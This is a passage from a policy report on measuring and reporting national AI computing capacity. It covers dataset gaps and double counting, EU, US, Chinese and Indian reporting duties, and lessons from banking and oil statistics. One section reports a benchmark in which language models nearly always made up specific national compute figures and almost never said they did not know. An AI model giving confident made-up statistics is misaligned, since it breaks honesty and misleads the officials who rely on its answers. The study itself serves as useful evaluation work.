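Mean log deviation = average over countries of ln(mean compute per country ÷ this country's compute)

The mean log deviation is zero when every country has the same amount of compute. In the earlier example of three invented countries, it is 0.24 when compute is counted by location and 1.23 when it is counted by owner. Unlike the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, it responds strongly to countries with very little compute, which makes it better suited to measuring a compute divide. But the formula can't include a country with no compute, because that would mean dividing by zero. Most countries have nothing on the TOP500, so a result based on that list depends heavily on how researchers treat those countries.

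Bianchini and colleagues find that supercomputing capacity is concentrating in a few countries and that emerging economies have very little of it. That is very likely true, but changes in the index after 2022 partly reflect China's withdrawal from the list. They also find that countries with more capacity publish more breakthrough papers that combine AI with supercomputing. They caution that they cannot tell from their data whether the computers caused the breakthroughs, since strong institutions may adopt new tools earlier.

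Even figures from the same dataset can be inconsistent. In Pilz and colleagues' dataset, the combined 16-bit performance of American clusters is 4.8 times that of Chinese clusters, which matches their shares of 75% and 15%. In H100 equivalents, the ratio is 7.7 to 1, with 850,000 for the United States and 110,000 for China. One likely reason for the difference is that China may have more chips with no 8-bit mode, which count for less in H100 equivalents. The paper describes the American lead as almost ninefold, which matches neither ratio.

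### What goes wrong in the data

Most of the compute missing from the dataset is missing because its owners keep it secret. Google used its TPUs only in its own data centres during the study period, so it had no customers to attract by announcing new clusters. Nvidia and AMD sell to many buyers and like to publicise successful projects, which helps explain why the dataset covers their chips better.

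In its public dataset, Epoch AI hides the names of Chinese clusters, rounds their figures to one significant digit and shares the full records only with some trusted researchers. It does this because Chinese websites have removed information, or replaced it with malware, after Western reports cited them. With this rounding, the dataset would list a cluster of 14,900 chips as 10,000 and one of 15,000 as 20,000. Outsiders can't check China's 15% share against the original records.

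Companies that do publish tend to disclose selectively. They may announce their largest cluster and leave out dozens of smaller ones, or give only a vague figure. Amazon advertised clusters with "more than 4,000" A100s, and the cloud company Vultr offered "thousands" of AMD chips. Pilz and colleagues had to turn such phrases into numbers. Governments are usually more open about their machines, so the dataset probably overstates the public sector's share of compute. It may also overstate the share of a country whose clusters belong mainly to universities relative to one whose clusters belong mainly to companies.

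A country can disappear from public lists while still building supercomputers, as China did. According to Pilz and colleagues, announcements of Chinese supercomputers frequently led to US sanctions in the late 2010s and early 2020s. The targets included Sugon, a Chinese computer maker, and several national supercomputing centres. Chinese owners then stopped entering the TOP500. In the GPU clusters dataset, China's share rose to about 40% at the start of 2022 and fell to 15% by March 2025. The researchers are unsure whether the rise was real or a result of their low coverage. Anyone using the series to argue that export controls cut China's share would first have to settle whether the rise was real.

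Smuggling hides chips from both sellers' records and buyers' announcements. Epoch AI puts Chinese companies' share of recent AI compute at just over 5%. Adding its median estimate for smuggling would raise that share to more than 8%, and the top of its range would raise it to about 13%.

Counting announced clusters can cause an error in the other direction. The planned clusters in the dataset would contain 920,000 H100s, more than the 830,000 H100s and H200s in the clusters that were already running. Pilz and colleagues excluded planned clusters from the shares, but a reader who counted every record in the dataset could include more planned hardware than existing hardware. This would most inflate the shares of countries with large plans and few working chips.

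Old chips often stay in the dataset after they are switched off, because their owners rarely announce it. The dataset still lists about 26,000 of Nvidia's Tesla K20X, a chip from 2012, though probably few are still in use. Such chips are so slow that they barely affect total computing speed, but they can distort a count of chips. Nvidia's V100s, for example, make up about a tenth of the chips in the dataset but only 2.4% of its total 16-bit speed.

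Rented clusters are easy to count twice, once under the cloud company that owns them and once under the customer that uses them. For example, xAI trained Grok-2 on Oracle's cloud, and the dataset includes an Oracle cluster of H100s that could be the one it used, although nobody has confirmed this. The researchers removed 92 entries that they thought had more than a 25% chance of being duplicates. This must have removed some real clusters too, because an entry with a 30% chance of being a duplicate is more likely than not to be genuine.

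Upgrades also create duplicates. Epoch AI starts a new record when a cluster's speed grows by more than 20% or its owner replaces most of the chips. If a cluster grew from 100,000 chips to 200,000, adding both records would give 300,000. The dataset links each old record to its replacement so that users can avoid double counting, but someone copying figures from news stories would have no such link.

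### Figures that language models make up

An official might ask a chatbot for a country's compute. To test how well that works, Hung (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance*, asked four models, from Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek, for 18 kinds of national statistics on AI, covering various years from 2010 to 2023. The two that concerned computing were the total compute used to train the AI models released in a country and the total size of those models.

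For these two statistics, only 1.8% of the answers came within 10% of the recorded value, compared with 27.4% across all 18 statistics. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick got none of 342 answers right. The basic prompt asked for a number only if the information was available to the model, yet the four models nearly always gave a specific number, and responded that they did not know in fewer than 0.1% of all their answers.

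Hung counts every number outside the 10% margin as a fabrication, which is harsh for quantities that can differ between countries by a factor of a million. An answer that was off by 20% would still be useful. The test also concerned the compute behind published models rather than the chips installed in a country, and the models tested date from 2024 and 2025. Newer models that search the web may do better, but most countries have no reliable published figure for them to find.

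## What do governments already require operators to report?

Governments collect a lot of information about data centres and a little about AI training, but none of the rules described here requires an operator to publish how many AI chips it has. The European Union has the broadest reporting scheme, which it designed to save energy. The United States had the rule closest to compute reporting but repealed it after 15 months. China and India publish their own figures, but neither country bases them on a public register of operators.

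| Duty | Who reports | Threshold | Main contents | What becomes public | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data centre reporting | Data centre operators | 500 kW of installed IT power | Power, energy, water, server capacity | National and EU totals and averages | Set by each member state |
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models | 10²⁵ operations for notification | Compute used in training | Names of the largest models | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
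| US order of 2023 (revoked) | Holders of large clusters | 10²⁰ operations per second | Location and total computing power | Nothing | Up to $10,000 or a year in prison |
| US export licensing | Exporters to restricted destinations | Depends on chip and destination | Chip model, quantity, buyer | No individual records | Up to 20 years in prison |

### Europe's data centre database

Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024), operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power must report to a European database by 15 May each year on the previous calendar year. At the power per chip assumed earlier for Nvidia's B200, 500 kilowatts could run about 240 chips, or 600 H100e, so even a modest AI cluster could meet the threshold if it had a building to itself. The parent law, the Energy Efficiency Directive, exempts data centres that serve only defence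 or civil protection.

Each operator gives the site's name, owner, municipality, type and opening date, followed by 24 indicators. Most of these concern energy, water, waste heat and cooling. Others cover floor area, storage, data traffic and server capacity.

None of the figures that operators must report identifies AI chips. The closest is server capacity, which operators calculate from SERT, a standard test of server performance. If they have no test result for a server, they may look up a value by the part number of its central processor. Two servers with the same central processor could then get the same score, even if one also contained eight AI chips. The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), a consultants' study of the first reports, says the measure may have been too vague to capture servers with GPUs.

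According to the EUDCA, the European data centre industry's association, operators have to report server capacity only for equipment installed after 6 June 2024, and did not have to report it at all in the first reporting round. The Commission's list of figures to be published does not include it.

Installed power is more useful, but operators can measure it in two ways. The standard way is to add up the power demand of the equipment in the building. An operator that cannot do this may report the maximum load the building can support. A data centre built for 100 MW but holding 40 MW of equipment could therefore add either 40 MW or 100 MW to its country's total.

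The database also doesn't reliably show who owns compute. Operators name the owner of the data centre, but in a colocation data centre, which rents out space and power, the customers own the servers. If Microsoft installed 50,000 chips in a building owned by a property company, the entry would name the property company. Colocation data centres made up 54% of the sites in the first round of reporting, so the database could not show how much compute each company owns even if it counted chips.

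### What outsiders can see

The Commission can see every report, and each member state can see those from its own territory. Both must keep the figures for individual sites confidential, and the regulation treats those figures as commercially sensitive when the public requests documents. Even the consultants who assessed the first round of reports received only selected indicators, without names or detailed locations.

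According to the European Commission's (2026) draft of its newer rating rules, the directive also requires member states to make operators publish information about their own sites, separately from the aggregated EU database. Operators can leave out legally protected trade secrets. A researcher who collected these disclosures might learn a good deal about energy use, but not the number of chips.

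For each country, the Commission publishes the number of reporting sites, their distribution by size, their total installed IT power, and their energy and water use. It also publishes averages for efficiency and renewable energy. The top size class starts at 10 MW, so a 12 MW data centre and a 1,000 MW campus fall into the same class.

Even a complete total for installed power wouldn't show how much AI compute a country has, because the published figures don't give the share of power used for AI. A country reporting 1,000 MW would have the equivalent of about 60,000 H100s if 5% of that power ran B200s and their supporting equipment, and about 600,000 if half did.

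### The first round of reports

The first reports were due in September 2024 and covered 2023. By 20 June 2025, 770 data centres had reported, or 35% of an estimated 2,199. The compliance rate is unknown because both counts include sites too small to have to report, some of which did so voluntarily or under stricter national rules. One table in the European Commission's assessment lists 608 of the 770 as above 500 kilowatts, while another implies 597.

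| | Estimated data centres | Reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 456 | 335 | 73% |
| France | 264 | 133 | 50% |
| Netherlands | 192 | 85 | 44% |
| Italy | 178 | 23 | 13% |
| Ireland | 123 | 18 | 15% |
| Sweden | 103 | 7 | 7% |
| Finland | 72 | 25 | 35% |
| **EU** | **2,199** | **770** | **35%** |

Reporting gaps vary enough between countries to reverse a ranking. The consultants estimate that Sweden has more data centres than Finland, but the reports list more than three times as many in Finland as in Sweden. They estimate that Germany has almost four times as many as Ireland, while the reports list nearly 19 times as many. Five countries supplied nothing, and the consultants had to leave out a sixth, Estonia, because it gave ranges instead of exact numbers.

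Part of the problem was that no member state could supply a full list of the data centres on its territory, so the authorities did not know exactly who was failing to report. Colocation operators often lacked data on their customers' servers or had signed confidentiality clauses that prevented them from sharing it. Other operators had trouble with the reporting website, especially when uploading data for many sites at once. A register of chips would have the same problem with colocation, so it would probably need to make whoever owns the servers responsible for reporting.

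The reports also contained mistakes. The consultants judged 76.8% of the participating data centres reliable, but only 68.7% passed a check on full-load hours, which is a site's yearly energy use divided by its installed power. Some results were impossible because they exceeded the 8,760 hours in a year, and others were below 50 hours.

The averages suggest that errors in a few large entries could distort the totals. The average site reported 17,075 kilowatts of installed IT power, which would use about 150 million kilowatt-hours if it ran at full load all year. Reported IT energy use averaged 15 million kilowatt-hours, about 10% of that. The same calculation with medians gives a more plausible 48%. Some of the difference may come from new sites that had barely started running, or from operators who entered watts as kilowatts. Anyone using a country's total power as a rough ceiling on its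 AI compute would need to rule out such errors first.

The Commission's regulation has no penalty clause, because the directive leaves penalties to national law. Germany's Energy Efficiency Act applies from 300 kilowatts and allows fines of up to €100,000 for some breaches. Germany also had the highest reporting rate, but the assessment did not test whether the threat of fines was the reason.

Slow publication is another weakness, because AI compute is growing so fast. The European Commission published the assessment in July 2025, 18 months after the end of the year it described. If the world's AI compute grew 2.6-fold a year, it roughly quadrupled in those 18 months. The Commission now also runs an online dashboard of the aggregated data, which could shorten the delay.

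### New European rules

On 21 September 2026 the Commission published rules for rating individual data centres above 500 kilowatts. The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026) reports that the ratings will cover resource use, reuse of waste heat, clean power generated on site, and flexibility in electricity use. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, had two months to scrutinise the rules before they could enter into force. The Commission expects the first labels in 2027 and plans a review by the end of 2028.

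Labels would give the public official information about individual sites instead of national averages. That would be a useful precedent for compute reporting, but none of the announced factors would distinguish an AI data centre from one that stores photographs.

The Commission is also considering minimum performance standards. Its consultation closes on 14 December 2026, and a legislative proposal should follow in the second quarter of 2027, according to Nordqvist's *EU publishes data-centre rating rules and opens consultation on minimum standards* (2026). However, Euronews' *EU wants more data centres but won't force new green commitments* (2026) reported that a leaked draft from November contained no new binding environmental commitments.

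The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act comes closer to measuring compute. Article 15 would have the Commission monitor how much computing capacity is available in the EU, how much data centre capacity users demand, and the gap between them. None of the existing duties covers demand. The Act would also create a public list of cloud services by level of sovereignty, which would give some information about who controls them. But monitoring available capacity does not necessarily mean counting AI chips, and an EU total would not show which universities or countries lack them.

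The Act is not yet law. The Commission proposed it on 3 June 2026, and the European Parliament's briefing *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), updated on 18 November, listed it as legislation in progress. According to the briefing, some stakeholders, mostly from outside the EU, consider the proposal discriminatory.

### Compute in the EU's AI Act

One EU law, the AI Act, already requires developers of general-purpose models to document the computing resources they used for training and to give this information to the EU's AI Office on request. Developers must also notify the Commission when a model's training compute passes 10²⁵ operations, about a fiftieth of the estimated training compute of Grok 4. These duties began in August 2025, according to Prabhakar and colleagues.

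The AI Act covers developers outside Europe if they offer their models in the EU, so it reaches many of the largest users of compute. But developers report the compute used to train a model, not the number of chips they have. A company that trained one model and then used 90% of its chips for inference would report only the training compute. Companies that did the same training would report the same amount whether they owned the chips or rented them for a month. The AI Office must also protect trade secrets, so the public gets a list of the largest models without their training compute.

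### America's repealed reporting duty

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a computing cluster to report it if it could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second, was in a single data centre and had internal connections faster than 100 gigabits per second. Developers also had to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

The order did not specify the numerical precision for its threshold. A cluster would have needed about 50,000 H100s to reach it in 8-bit arithmetic, or about 100,000 in 16-bit. Even 50,000 H100s would provide more than 80 times the compute that a 500-kilowatt European data centre could hold.

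In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule, which it never finalized, to turn the order into a regular survey. The rule would have required companies to report every quarter and raised the minimum connection speed to 300 gigabits per second. The department estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time. The Defense Production Act, the survey's legal basis, protects business information from disclosure and allows fines of up to $10,000 or a year in prison for those who refuse to answer.

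President Trump was able to revoke the order in January 2025 without a vote in Congress because no statute specifically required the reporting. Prabhakar and colleagues observe that the United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute and that much of the federal approach relies on executive policy and existing agency powers. A reporting system that had to produce comparable figures for ten years would need a firmer legal basis.

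### American energy surveys and export licences

US federal energy statistics contain little information about AI computing capacity. The Energy Information Administration surveys energy use in commercial buildings, including some that contain data centres, but does not ask about AI chips. The best-known national estimate, that data centres used about 4.4% of US electricity in 2023, comes from a model that the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory built largely on equipment shipments, without requiring a report from every operator.

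Reporting requirements imposed in a hurry can be vulnerable to legal challenge. In early 2024 the Energy Information Administration used an emergency procedure to order cryptocurrency miners to report their electricity use. A mining company and an industry group sued, a court in Texas blocked the survey, and the agency agreed to abandon it and destroy the data it had received. The dispute was about the emergency procedure, so a court might still allow a survey introduced in the ordinary way.

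Export licences contain much better data on chips. A company that wants to ship controlled chips to a restricted destination must state the model, the quantity, the buyer and the intended user. Wilful violations can lead to 20 years in prison. But the government keeps individual applications confidential, and they don't cover chips sold within the United States or exports that need no licence. They also describe a sale, so a licence for 10,000 chips in 2024 does not prove that the buyer still has them.

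Two bills introduced in Congress in 2025 would add to these records. The Clean Cloud Act would collect electricity data from data centres with more than 100 kilowatts of installed IT power, a fifth of the European threshold. The Chip Security Act would require export-controlled chips to have a way to verify their location and require exporters to report signs of diversion. As introduced, neither bill would produce a public count of chips or their owners.

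### China's official totals

China publishes a national total for computing power, which the United States does not. Officials put the total at 280 exaflops, or 2.8 × 10²⁰ operations per second, at the end of 2024. They classed 90 exaflops of this as "intelligent computing", meaning AI work. By June 2025, the industry ministry's figure for intelligent computing was 788 exaflops.

China's reported AI compute grew almost ninefold in six months, faster than its actual capacity did. The most likely explanation is that the earlier figure used 32-bit arithmetic and the later one 16-bit. Nvidia's V100 is about eight times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic as in 32-bit, and its A100 is 16 times as fast. Multiplying the earlier figure of 90 exaflops by eight gives 720, close to IDC's 16-bit estimate of 725 for the same date. If so, true growth was probably around 10%, and the headline figures can't be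 used as a series until someone converts them to the same precision.

The counting method matters as much as the precision. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the ministry, estimated China's computing power at 302 exaflops for 2022, based on several years of equipment shipments. The ministry's figure for data centres in use at the end of that year was 180 exaflops. The first method includes machines outside data centres and perhaps some that were idle. Neither total comes with a list of sites or chips, so outsiders cannot work out exactly which machines account for the difference.

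The institute also put China's share of the world's computing power at about a third in 2022. This is compatible with the 15% in Epoch AI's dataset because the institute counted ordinary servers as well as AI chips, while Epoch AI counted only large AI clusters.

China's rack counts are also easy to misread, because a "standard rack" is a unit of 2.5 kilowatts, not a physical cabinet. The ministry reported 10.85 million standard racks in use in June 2025, or about 27 gigawatts of capacity for all kinds of computing. One Nvidia rack with 72 chips would count as more than 40 standard racks.

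The ministry does not publish the reports behind its totals or say what share of operators supplied data. The government also set a target for total capacity in 2023, 300 exaflops by 2025, which gave local authorities a reason to report high figures.

### Inventories of public programmes

India publishes fewer figures, but they are easier to use. Its IndiaAI Mission pays part of the cost when start-ups, researchers and public bodies rent AI chips from approved cloud companies. In January 2025 the government announced that companies had offered 18,693 chips, including 12,896 H100s and 1,480 H200s. Those two models alone come to 14,376 H100e, whereas China's totals cannot be converted this way. By the end of 2025 the programme had more than 38,000 chips.

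The cloud companies supply this information to win government business, so India did not need a reporting law. But the inventory covers only the programme, so it leaves out chips that Indian companies keep for themselves, chips that foreign cloud companies rent out on their own terms, and chips that Indian users rent abroad. An offer of chips also doesn't prove that they are installed and available. The number of applicants who received chips would be a better measure of access than the number of chips on offer.

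Other governments publish the hardware specifications of individual public machines. Britain, for example, reports that its Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips. Prabhakar and colleagues caution that who can use a machine depends on its access rules, which a chip count doesn't show. They also don't present documented facilities as national totals, because public sources rarely list all private clusters or show how heavily their owners use them. For Singapore, they could give only a budget of S$270 million to expand the national supercomputing centre and related training.

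### What companies disclose anyway

Companies listed on American stock exchanges must publish their revenue, capital spending, major commitments and material risks. They also state how many years they expect their servers to last, which helps analysts estimate when old chips will leave service. American accounting rules require a company to disclose when one customer provides 10% or more of its revenue, though it need not name the customer. Nvidia's filings can therefore show that a few buyers account for much of its sales without naming them.

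None of these rules requires a count of chips. The capital spending that a cloud company reports includes land, buildings and ordinary servers, and is rarely broken down by country. Auditors check the amounts, so filings are more dependable than press reports. Misleading investors about money is an offence, but companies can usually leave out the number of chips without breaking the law. Private companies do not have to file unless another rule requires it.

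AI developers sometimes disclose compute in the documents that accompany a new model. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators. Nine of the indicators concern compute and cover hardware, the amount of computation, energy use, and how the company allocates its compute. The researchers asked the companies for reports and gathered the information themselves for six that did not provide one. Training compute was among the topics companies disclosed least about.

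The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some of the fall may be because the researchers made the test harder by changing many indicators, and because they added companies such as xAI, which scored 14. But some companies also withdrew information. In 2024 AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed that it had used 6 × 10²³ operations to train its model. In 2025 it no longer disclosed its training compute, although it still had one of the three highest scores. IBM scored 95, which suggests that a company can disclose far more than most do and stay in business.

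Disclosures about training would be a weak substitute for a register. If AI21 Labs had used H100s at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, its training run would have taken about 417,000 chip-hours. The same total could come from 1,000 chips running for 17 days or 100 chips running for almost six months. The 2023 and 2024 editions of the index also asked who owned the hardware. That is more useful for measuring concentration, but the question covered only the hardware used to train one model.

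Voluntary disclosure is also weakest where compute is most concentrated. Bahi, Ourici and Gasmi (2026) report in *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* that the developers of several recent leading models have not fully disclosed their training compute or energy use, and they call for mandatory disclosure. Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to improve transparency on many of the topics where it is lacking.

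### What could be combined today

Analysts can make some useful estimates without a new law. For Ireland, they could use the European database for installed IT power, OECD.AI for the types of chip on offer, and Epoch AI for the largest sites. Building and air-quality permits could fill some gaps. If every data centre reported correctly, the national power total would set an upper limit on the number of AI chips in Ireland, apart from those in exempt or very small sites. The current total does not set that limit because it covers only 18 of an estimated 123 sites.

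Joining these records is difficult because they have no common identifier for sites or companies. The same building might appear under its landlord's name in the European database, under a region's name on a cloud company's website, and under its tenant's name in Epoch AI's data. The Commission could match some of the records because the confidential reports give it each site's municipality, owner and power, but an outside researcher would have to guess. Financial filings add little about individual sites because they usually cover a company's operations worldwide.

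Officials with full access to all these records would still not know how many AI chips of each model are in each data centre. Export licences give the chip model and quantity for some foreign sales, but not the current stock. The European database gives a data centre's location without identifying who owns the chips inside. The AI Act covers the compute used to train an AI model, but not the compute used to run it for users.

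The largest gap is in reporting on access. None of these laws requires cloud companies to report how much AI compute they rent to universities, start-ups or users in poorer countries, or how many requests they turn down. They also don't require owners to report how long their AI chips sit idle. The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would start to measure demand, but only within the EU. For most of the world, evidence of unmet need would still come only from interviews, surveys and applications to public programmes.

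## How could a global reporting system be built and checked?

No international body has committed any country to report its AI compute. The OECD has worked out much of what governments might measure, and nearly every country belongs to the United Nations, but neither organization regularly collects chip figures from governments. International statistics on banking and oil show how such a system could work, even where companies are secretive.

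### What international bodies have done

The most detailed preparation for a global reporting system is the OECD's *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* (2023). It draws on an expert group with co-chairs from Nvidia, Anthropic and the British government. The group wanted each government to find out how much AI compute its country has, how much it needs, and how it compares with other countries.

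| Heading | Subject | Draft indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Supply of compute and demand for it | Processors and memory of large machines, share of capacity in use, number of users |
| Effectiveness | Skills, laws, research, cost and access rights | Students on relevant degree courses, price of an hour's rental |
| Resilience | Security, ownership, supply chains, environment | Domestic or foreign ownership of data centres, risks to chip supply |

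The indicators are proposals for discussion. The OECD warns that data for many of them may not be public, and that cloud companies may regard their capacity as commercially sensitive. It also leaves open whether a country's own compute includes foreign-owned machines or machines located abroad.

In March and April 2022 the expert group surveyed organisations, not countries. Of the 118 respondents, 37% came from companies, 30% from universities and 20% from governments. Only 27% of those who answered the question had metrics and tools in place to measure their own AI compute, and another 22% used some metrics irregularly. Many organisations would therefore have no data ready to submit if reporting became mandatory now. Just over half had trouble getting enough compute, and respondents named cost as the top barrier more often than availability (44% to 13%). Only 2% of respondents, about two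 people, were in Africa, so the survey provides little evidence about the places where compute is scarcest.

The expert group still exists, and its task, according to the OECD's *AI Compute*, is to help governments set up a basic framework for measuring and comparing domestic compute. The country data it offers come from cloud companies' listings, which show chip types but not quantities.

The OECD.AI Index is broader, combining 28 indicators on five areas of AI policy (OECD, 2026). The OECD updates it every year but does not intend it as a ranking or use it to prescribe policies. Because the indicators can change between editions, the OECD advises caution in comparing one year with the next. The index's technical paper also describes a procedure for filling in missing values. This is normal for a broad index, but in a register of chips it could make a country that had reported nothing look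 as if it had reported.

In August 2025, United Nations General Assembly resolution 79/325 set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and an annual meeting. The Panel reviews existing research and has no mandate to collect data from governments. Under the resolution, its reports can inform policy but not prescribe it. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Panel's co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies in July 2026 because they thought it would politicise the evidence. The Panel could therefore point out that most countries have no reliable figure for their compute, but it would probably not tell governments to report one.

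The Global Dialogue on AI Governance produces only summaries by its co-chairs and material for other UN processes, according to Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance*. These don't oblige countries to do anything. The first meeting took place in Geneva in July 2026 with delegations from 163 countries. In their summary, excerpted in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs saw emerging agreement that gaps in computing power, data and skills affect which countries can develop and govern AI. The summary also notes calls for more investment in computing power, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

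According to Tanner and colleagues, the consultations before the meeting drew more than 1,500 written submissions, and governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most other groups put safety first. Governments may therefore be more willing to fill in forms that help direct compute to them than forms that help others police them.

A 2024 policy brief on compute from T20 Brasil, the network of think tanks that advised the G20 under Brazil's presidency, recommended an agreement to invest in open alternatives to the big suppliers, plan shared regional facilities and study AI's environmental impact. It didn't propose that countries report their compute. It also recommended a ban on using chips' hardware for remote monitoring or shutdown without consensus, since a foreign government could use such a feature for surveillance. A register that relied on chips transmitting their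 location would face the same objection, so the checks described below use paper records, electricity data and inspections.

In the latest initiative, on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested starting with safety measures, testing and basic oversight requirements. The next day, in a speech to the Security Council, he called for common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). These proposals concern dangerous systems, and a country could accept all of them without disclosing any of its AI chips.

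Guterres made his first appeal at a summit in Barbados, where participants also proposed giving countries a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of GPUs. Whoever ran such a pool would need to know how much computing capacity its members already had, and could make reporting it a condition of joining.

### Lessons from banking and oil

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, publishes statistics on international lending. The Joint Organisations Data Initiative (JODI) publishes monthly figures on oil and, since 2014, gas.

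| | BIS banking statistics | JODI oil data |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Banks report to central banks, which send totals to the BIS | Ministries or statistical offices report to an international organisation |
| How secrets are kept | Central banks mark sensitive totals, which the BIS publishes only as part of larger ones | Companies' own returns stay with national authorities |
| How long it took | About two decades from the first figures in the 1960s to a full series by nationality in 1983 | Over four years from the first forms in 2001 to a public database in 2005 |

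The Bank for International Settlements counts the same lending in two ways. Suppose the London branch of a Japanese bank lends to a company in Brazil. The locational statistics count the loan under the United Kingdom, where the branch is, and the consolidated statistics count it under Japan, where the bank has its head office. The consolidated statistics also leave out loans between offices of the same bank. A compute register could likewise count Microsoft's chips in Dublin under Ireland in one table and under the United States in another, and the second table could leave out leases between Microsoft's subsidiaries.

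The Latin American debt crisis of 1982 made it obvious that both series were needed. Banks had lent heavily through foreign branches, so figures by location did not show how much each country's banks stood to lose. The BIS began its full consolidated series the next year and published it only twice a year until about 2000. A compute register that recorded only location at first could leave a similar gap, and adding owners later would mean going back to every operator.

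About 50 countries and territories contribute to the locational statistics and about 30 to the consolidated ones, but the results cover borrowers in more than 200 because banks report which country each borrower is in. Malawi's government doesn't have to report for the BIS to know roughly how much foreign banks have lent there. In the same way, a few governments could require their cloud companies to report how many chips they have in each country, and countries without the staff to run a survey would still appear in the results. The method would miss only locally owned chips, such as those of a national university.

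The Joint Organisations Data Initiative (JODI) began after energy ministers complained that poor data were making oil prices more volatile. Six organisations, including OPEC and the International Energy Agency, agreed on one short form and sent it to their members. Taking part is voluntary. JODI publishes imperfect figures but colours them by quality: blue for reasonably comparable figures, yellow for figures that readers should check against the notes, and white for unassessed figures. This lets governments publish rough data at first and improve them over time.

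Speed matters even more for compute than for oil. JODI took four years and seven months to go from its first forms to a public database. If work on a compute register started at the next Global Dialogue in May 2027 and took as long, the database would open in December 2031. By then, the world would have about 80 times as much AI compute as when the work began, assuming the recent growth rate of 2.6-fold a year continued. That rate may not last, but even with much slower growth, publishing a rough first edition early would be more useful than waiting for a perfect one.

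OPEC's production quotas give its members a reason to understate how much oil they pump. Its monthly report therefore prints members' own figures alongside estimates from outside sources such as trade publications, and OPEC relies on the outside estimates to judge whether members are keeping to their quotas. A compute register could likewise print Epoch AI's estimates next to official ones. Everyone could then see large differences without any official having to accuse a government of lying.

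Central banks can examine banks' books and punish them, but most countries have no regulator with similar power over data centres. The EU's first reporting round missed much of the data because authorities had no list of who should report.

### A minimum reporting form

Eight entries would be enough to answer most questions about who has compute.

| Entry | What to record | Problem it avoids |
|---|---|---|
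| Reporting unit | One line for all chips of the same model, at the same site, with the same owner | Separate national totals that nobody can combine |
| Threshold | Full form from 100 chips; short form from 10 for publicly funded bodies | Missing universities, or burdening every small firm |
| Chip class | Manufacturer, exact model and number of individual processors | Confusion over precision and two-chip packages |
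| Location | Country and a permanent site code, with the address kept confidential | Counting one site under two names |
| Owner | Legal owner, parent company and the parent's home country | Listing a landlord or subsidiary as the owner |
| Class of user | Share of the year's chip-hours by type and country of user | Treating hosted chips as accessible ones |
| Date | Stock installed on 31 December, with start and end dates for major users | Counting chips twice when they are sold |
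| Planned capacity | Chips on order and expected opening date, in a separate column | Adding announcements to working machines |

For example, an operator might report 10,000 Nvidia H200 chips at a site in Malaysia, with the chips owned by a subsidiary of an American company. The parent company's US operations use 60% of the site's chip-hours, Indonesian businesses use 30%, and Malaysian universities use 10%. A statistician can use that entry to assign all 10,000 chips to Malaysia by location, or all 10,000 to the United States by owner. The statistician can also divide them by user, with 6,000 assigned to the United States, 3,000 to Indonesia and 1,000 to Malaysia.

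The reporting form would need a short list of user classes, such as the owner itself, other AI developers, other businesses, universities and public bodies. A cloud company knows who pays the bill, but the customer may resell the time, so the form also needs an entry for resellers whose customers are unknown. Without it, operators would have to guess, and readers could not tell the guesses from known figures.

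The reporting date has to be the same for everyone. If a company in Singapore reports in June and sells 5,000 chips to one in Thailand in September, and the Thai company reports in December, both will count the same 5,000 chips.

The reporting threshold largely determines whether the register helps with unequal access or only with concentration. In an invented country with 25,000 chips, for example, one company has 20,000, ten smaller firms have 300 each, and fifty universities have 40 each.

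| Threshold | Returns to process | Chips covered | Universities covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chips | 1 | 20,000 (80%) | None |
| 100 chips | 11 | 23,000 (92%) | None |
| 10 chips | 61 | 25,000 (100%) | 50 |

With the highest threshold, a single company's return would cover most of the compute, but the national total would then reveal exactly how much that company has. This threshold would also leave out the universities, which may be the ones that need help. Requiring the short form only from publicly funded bodies would include the universities without burdening small private firms. The universities would need to state only the model and number of their chips, which many could copy from an invoice.

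Setting the threshold in H100e would exclude more users of old hardware than setting it by number of chips. For example, a threshold of 100 H100e would cover a company with 40 B200s but not a university with 1,000 V100s. A simple chip count is the better test of access, though it is a poor measure of capacity.

The form leaves out idle time, price and waiting lists. The OECD's draft indicators include the first two, and all three matter to users. But they change from week to week and are harder to check, so a first edition could omit them, and later editions could collect them from a sample of operators.

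### Who should report?

Operators, chipmakers and governments each see a different part of the picture, and each has reasons to distort it.

| Reporter | Knows best | Misses | Possible reason to misreport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | Chips installed, their location and paying customers | Customers' own servers in rented space, users behind resellers | Hiding plans from competitors |
| Chipmakers | Number and model of chips sold | Resale, storage, breakdowns, final user | Hiding sales that later reached a banned buyer |
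| Governments | Customs records, licences and public machines | Chips that residents rent abroad | Winning prestige or aid, avoiding sanctions |

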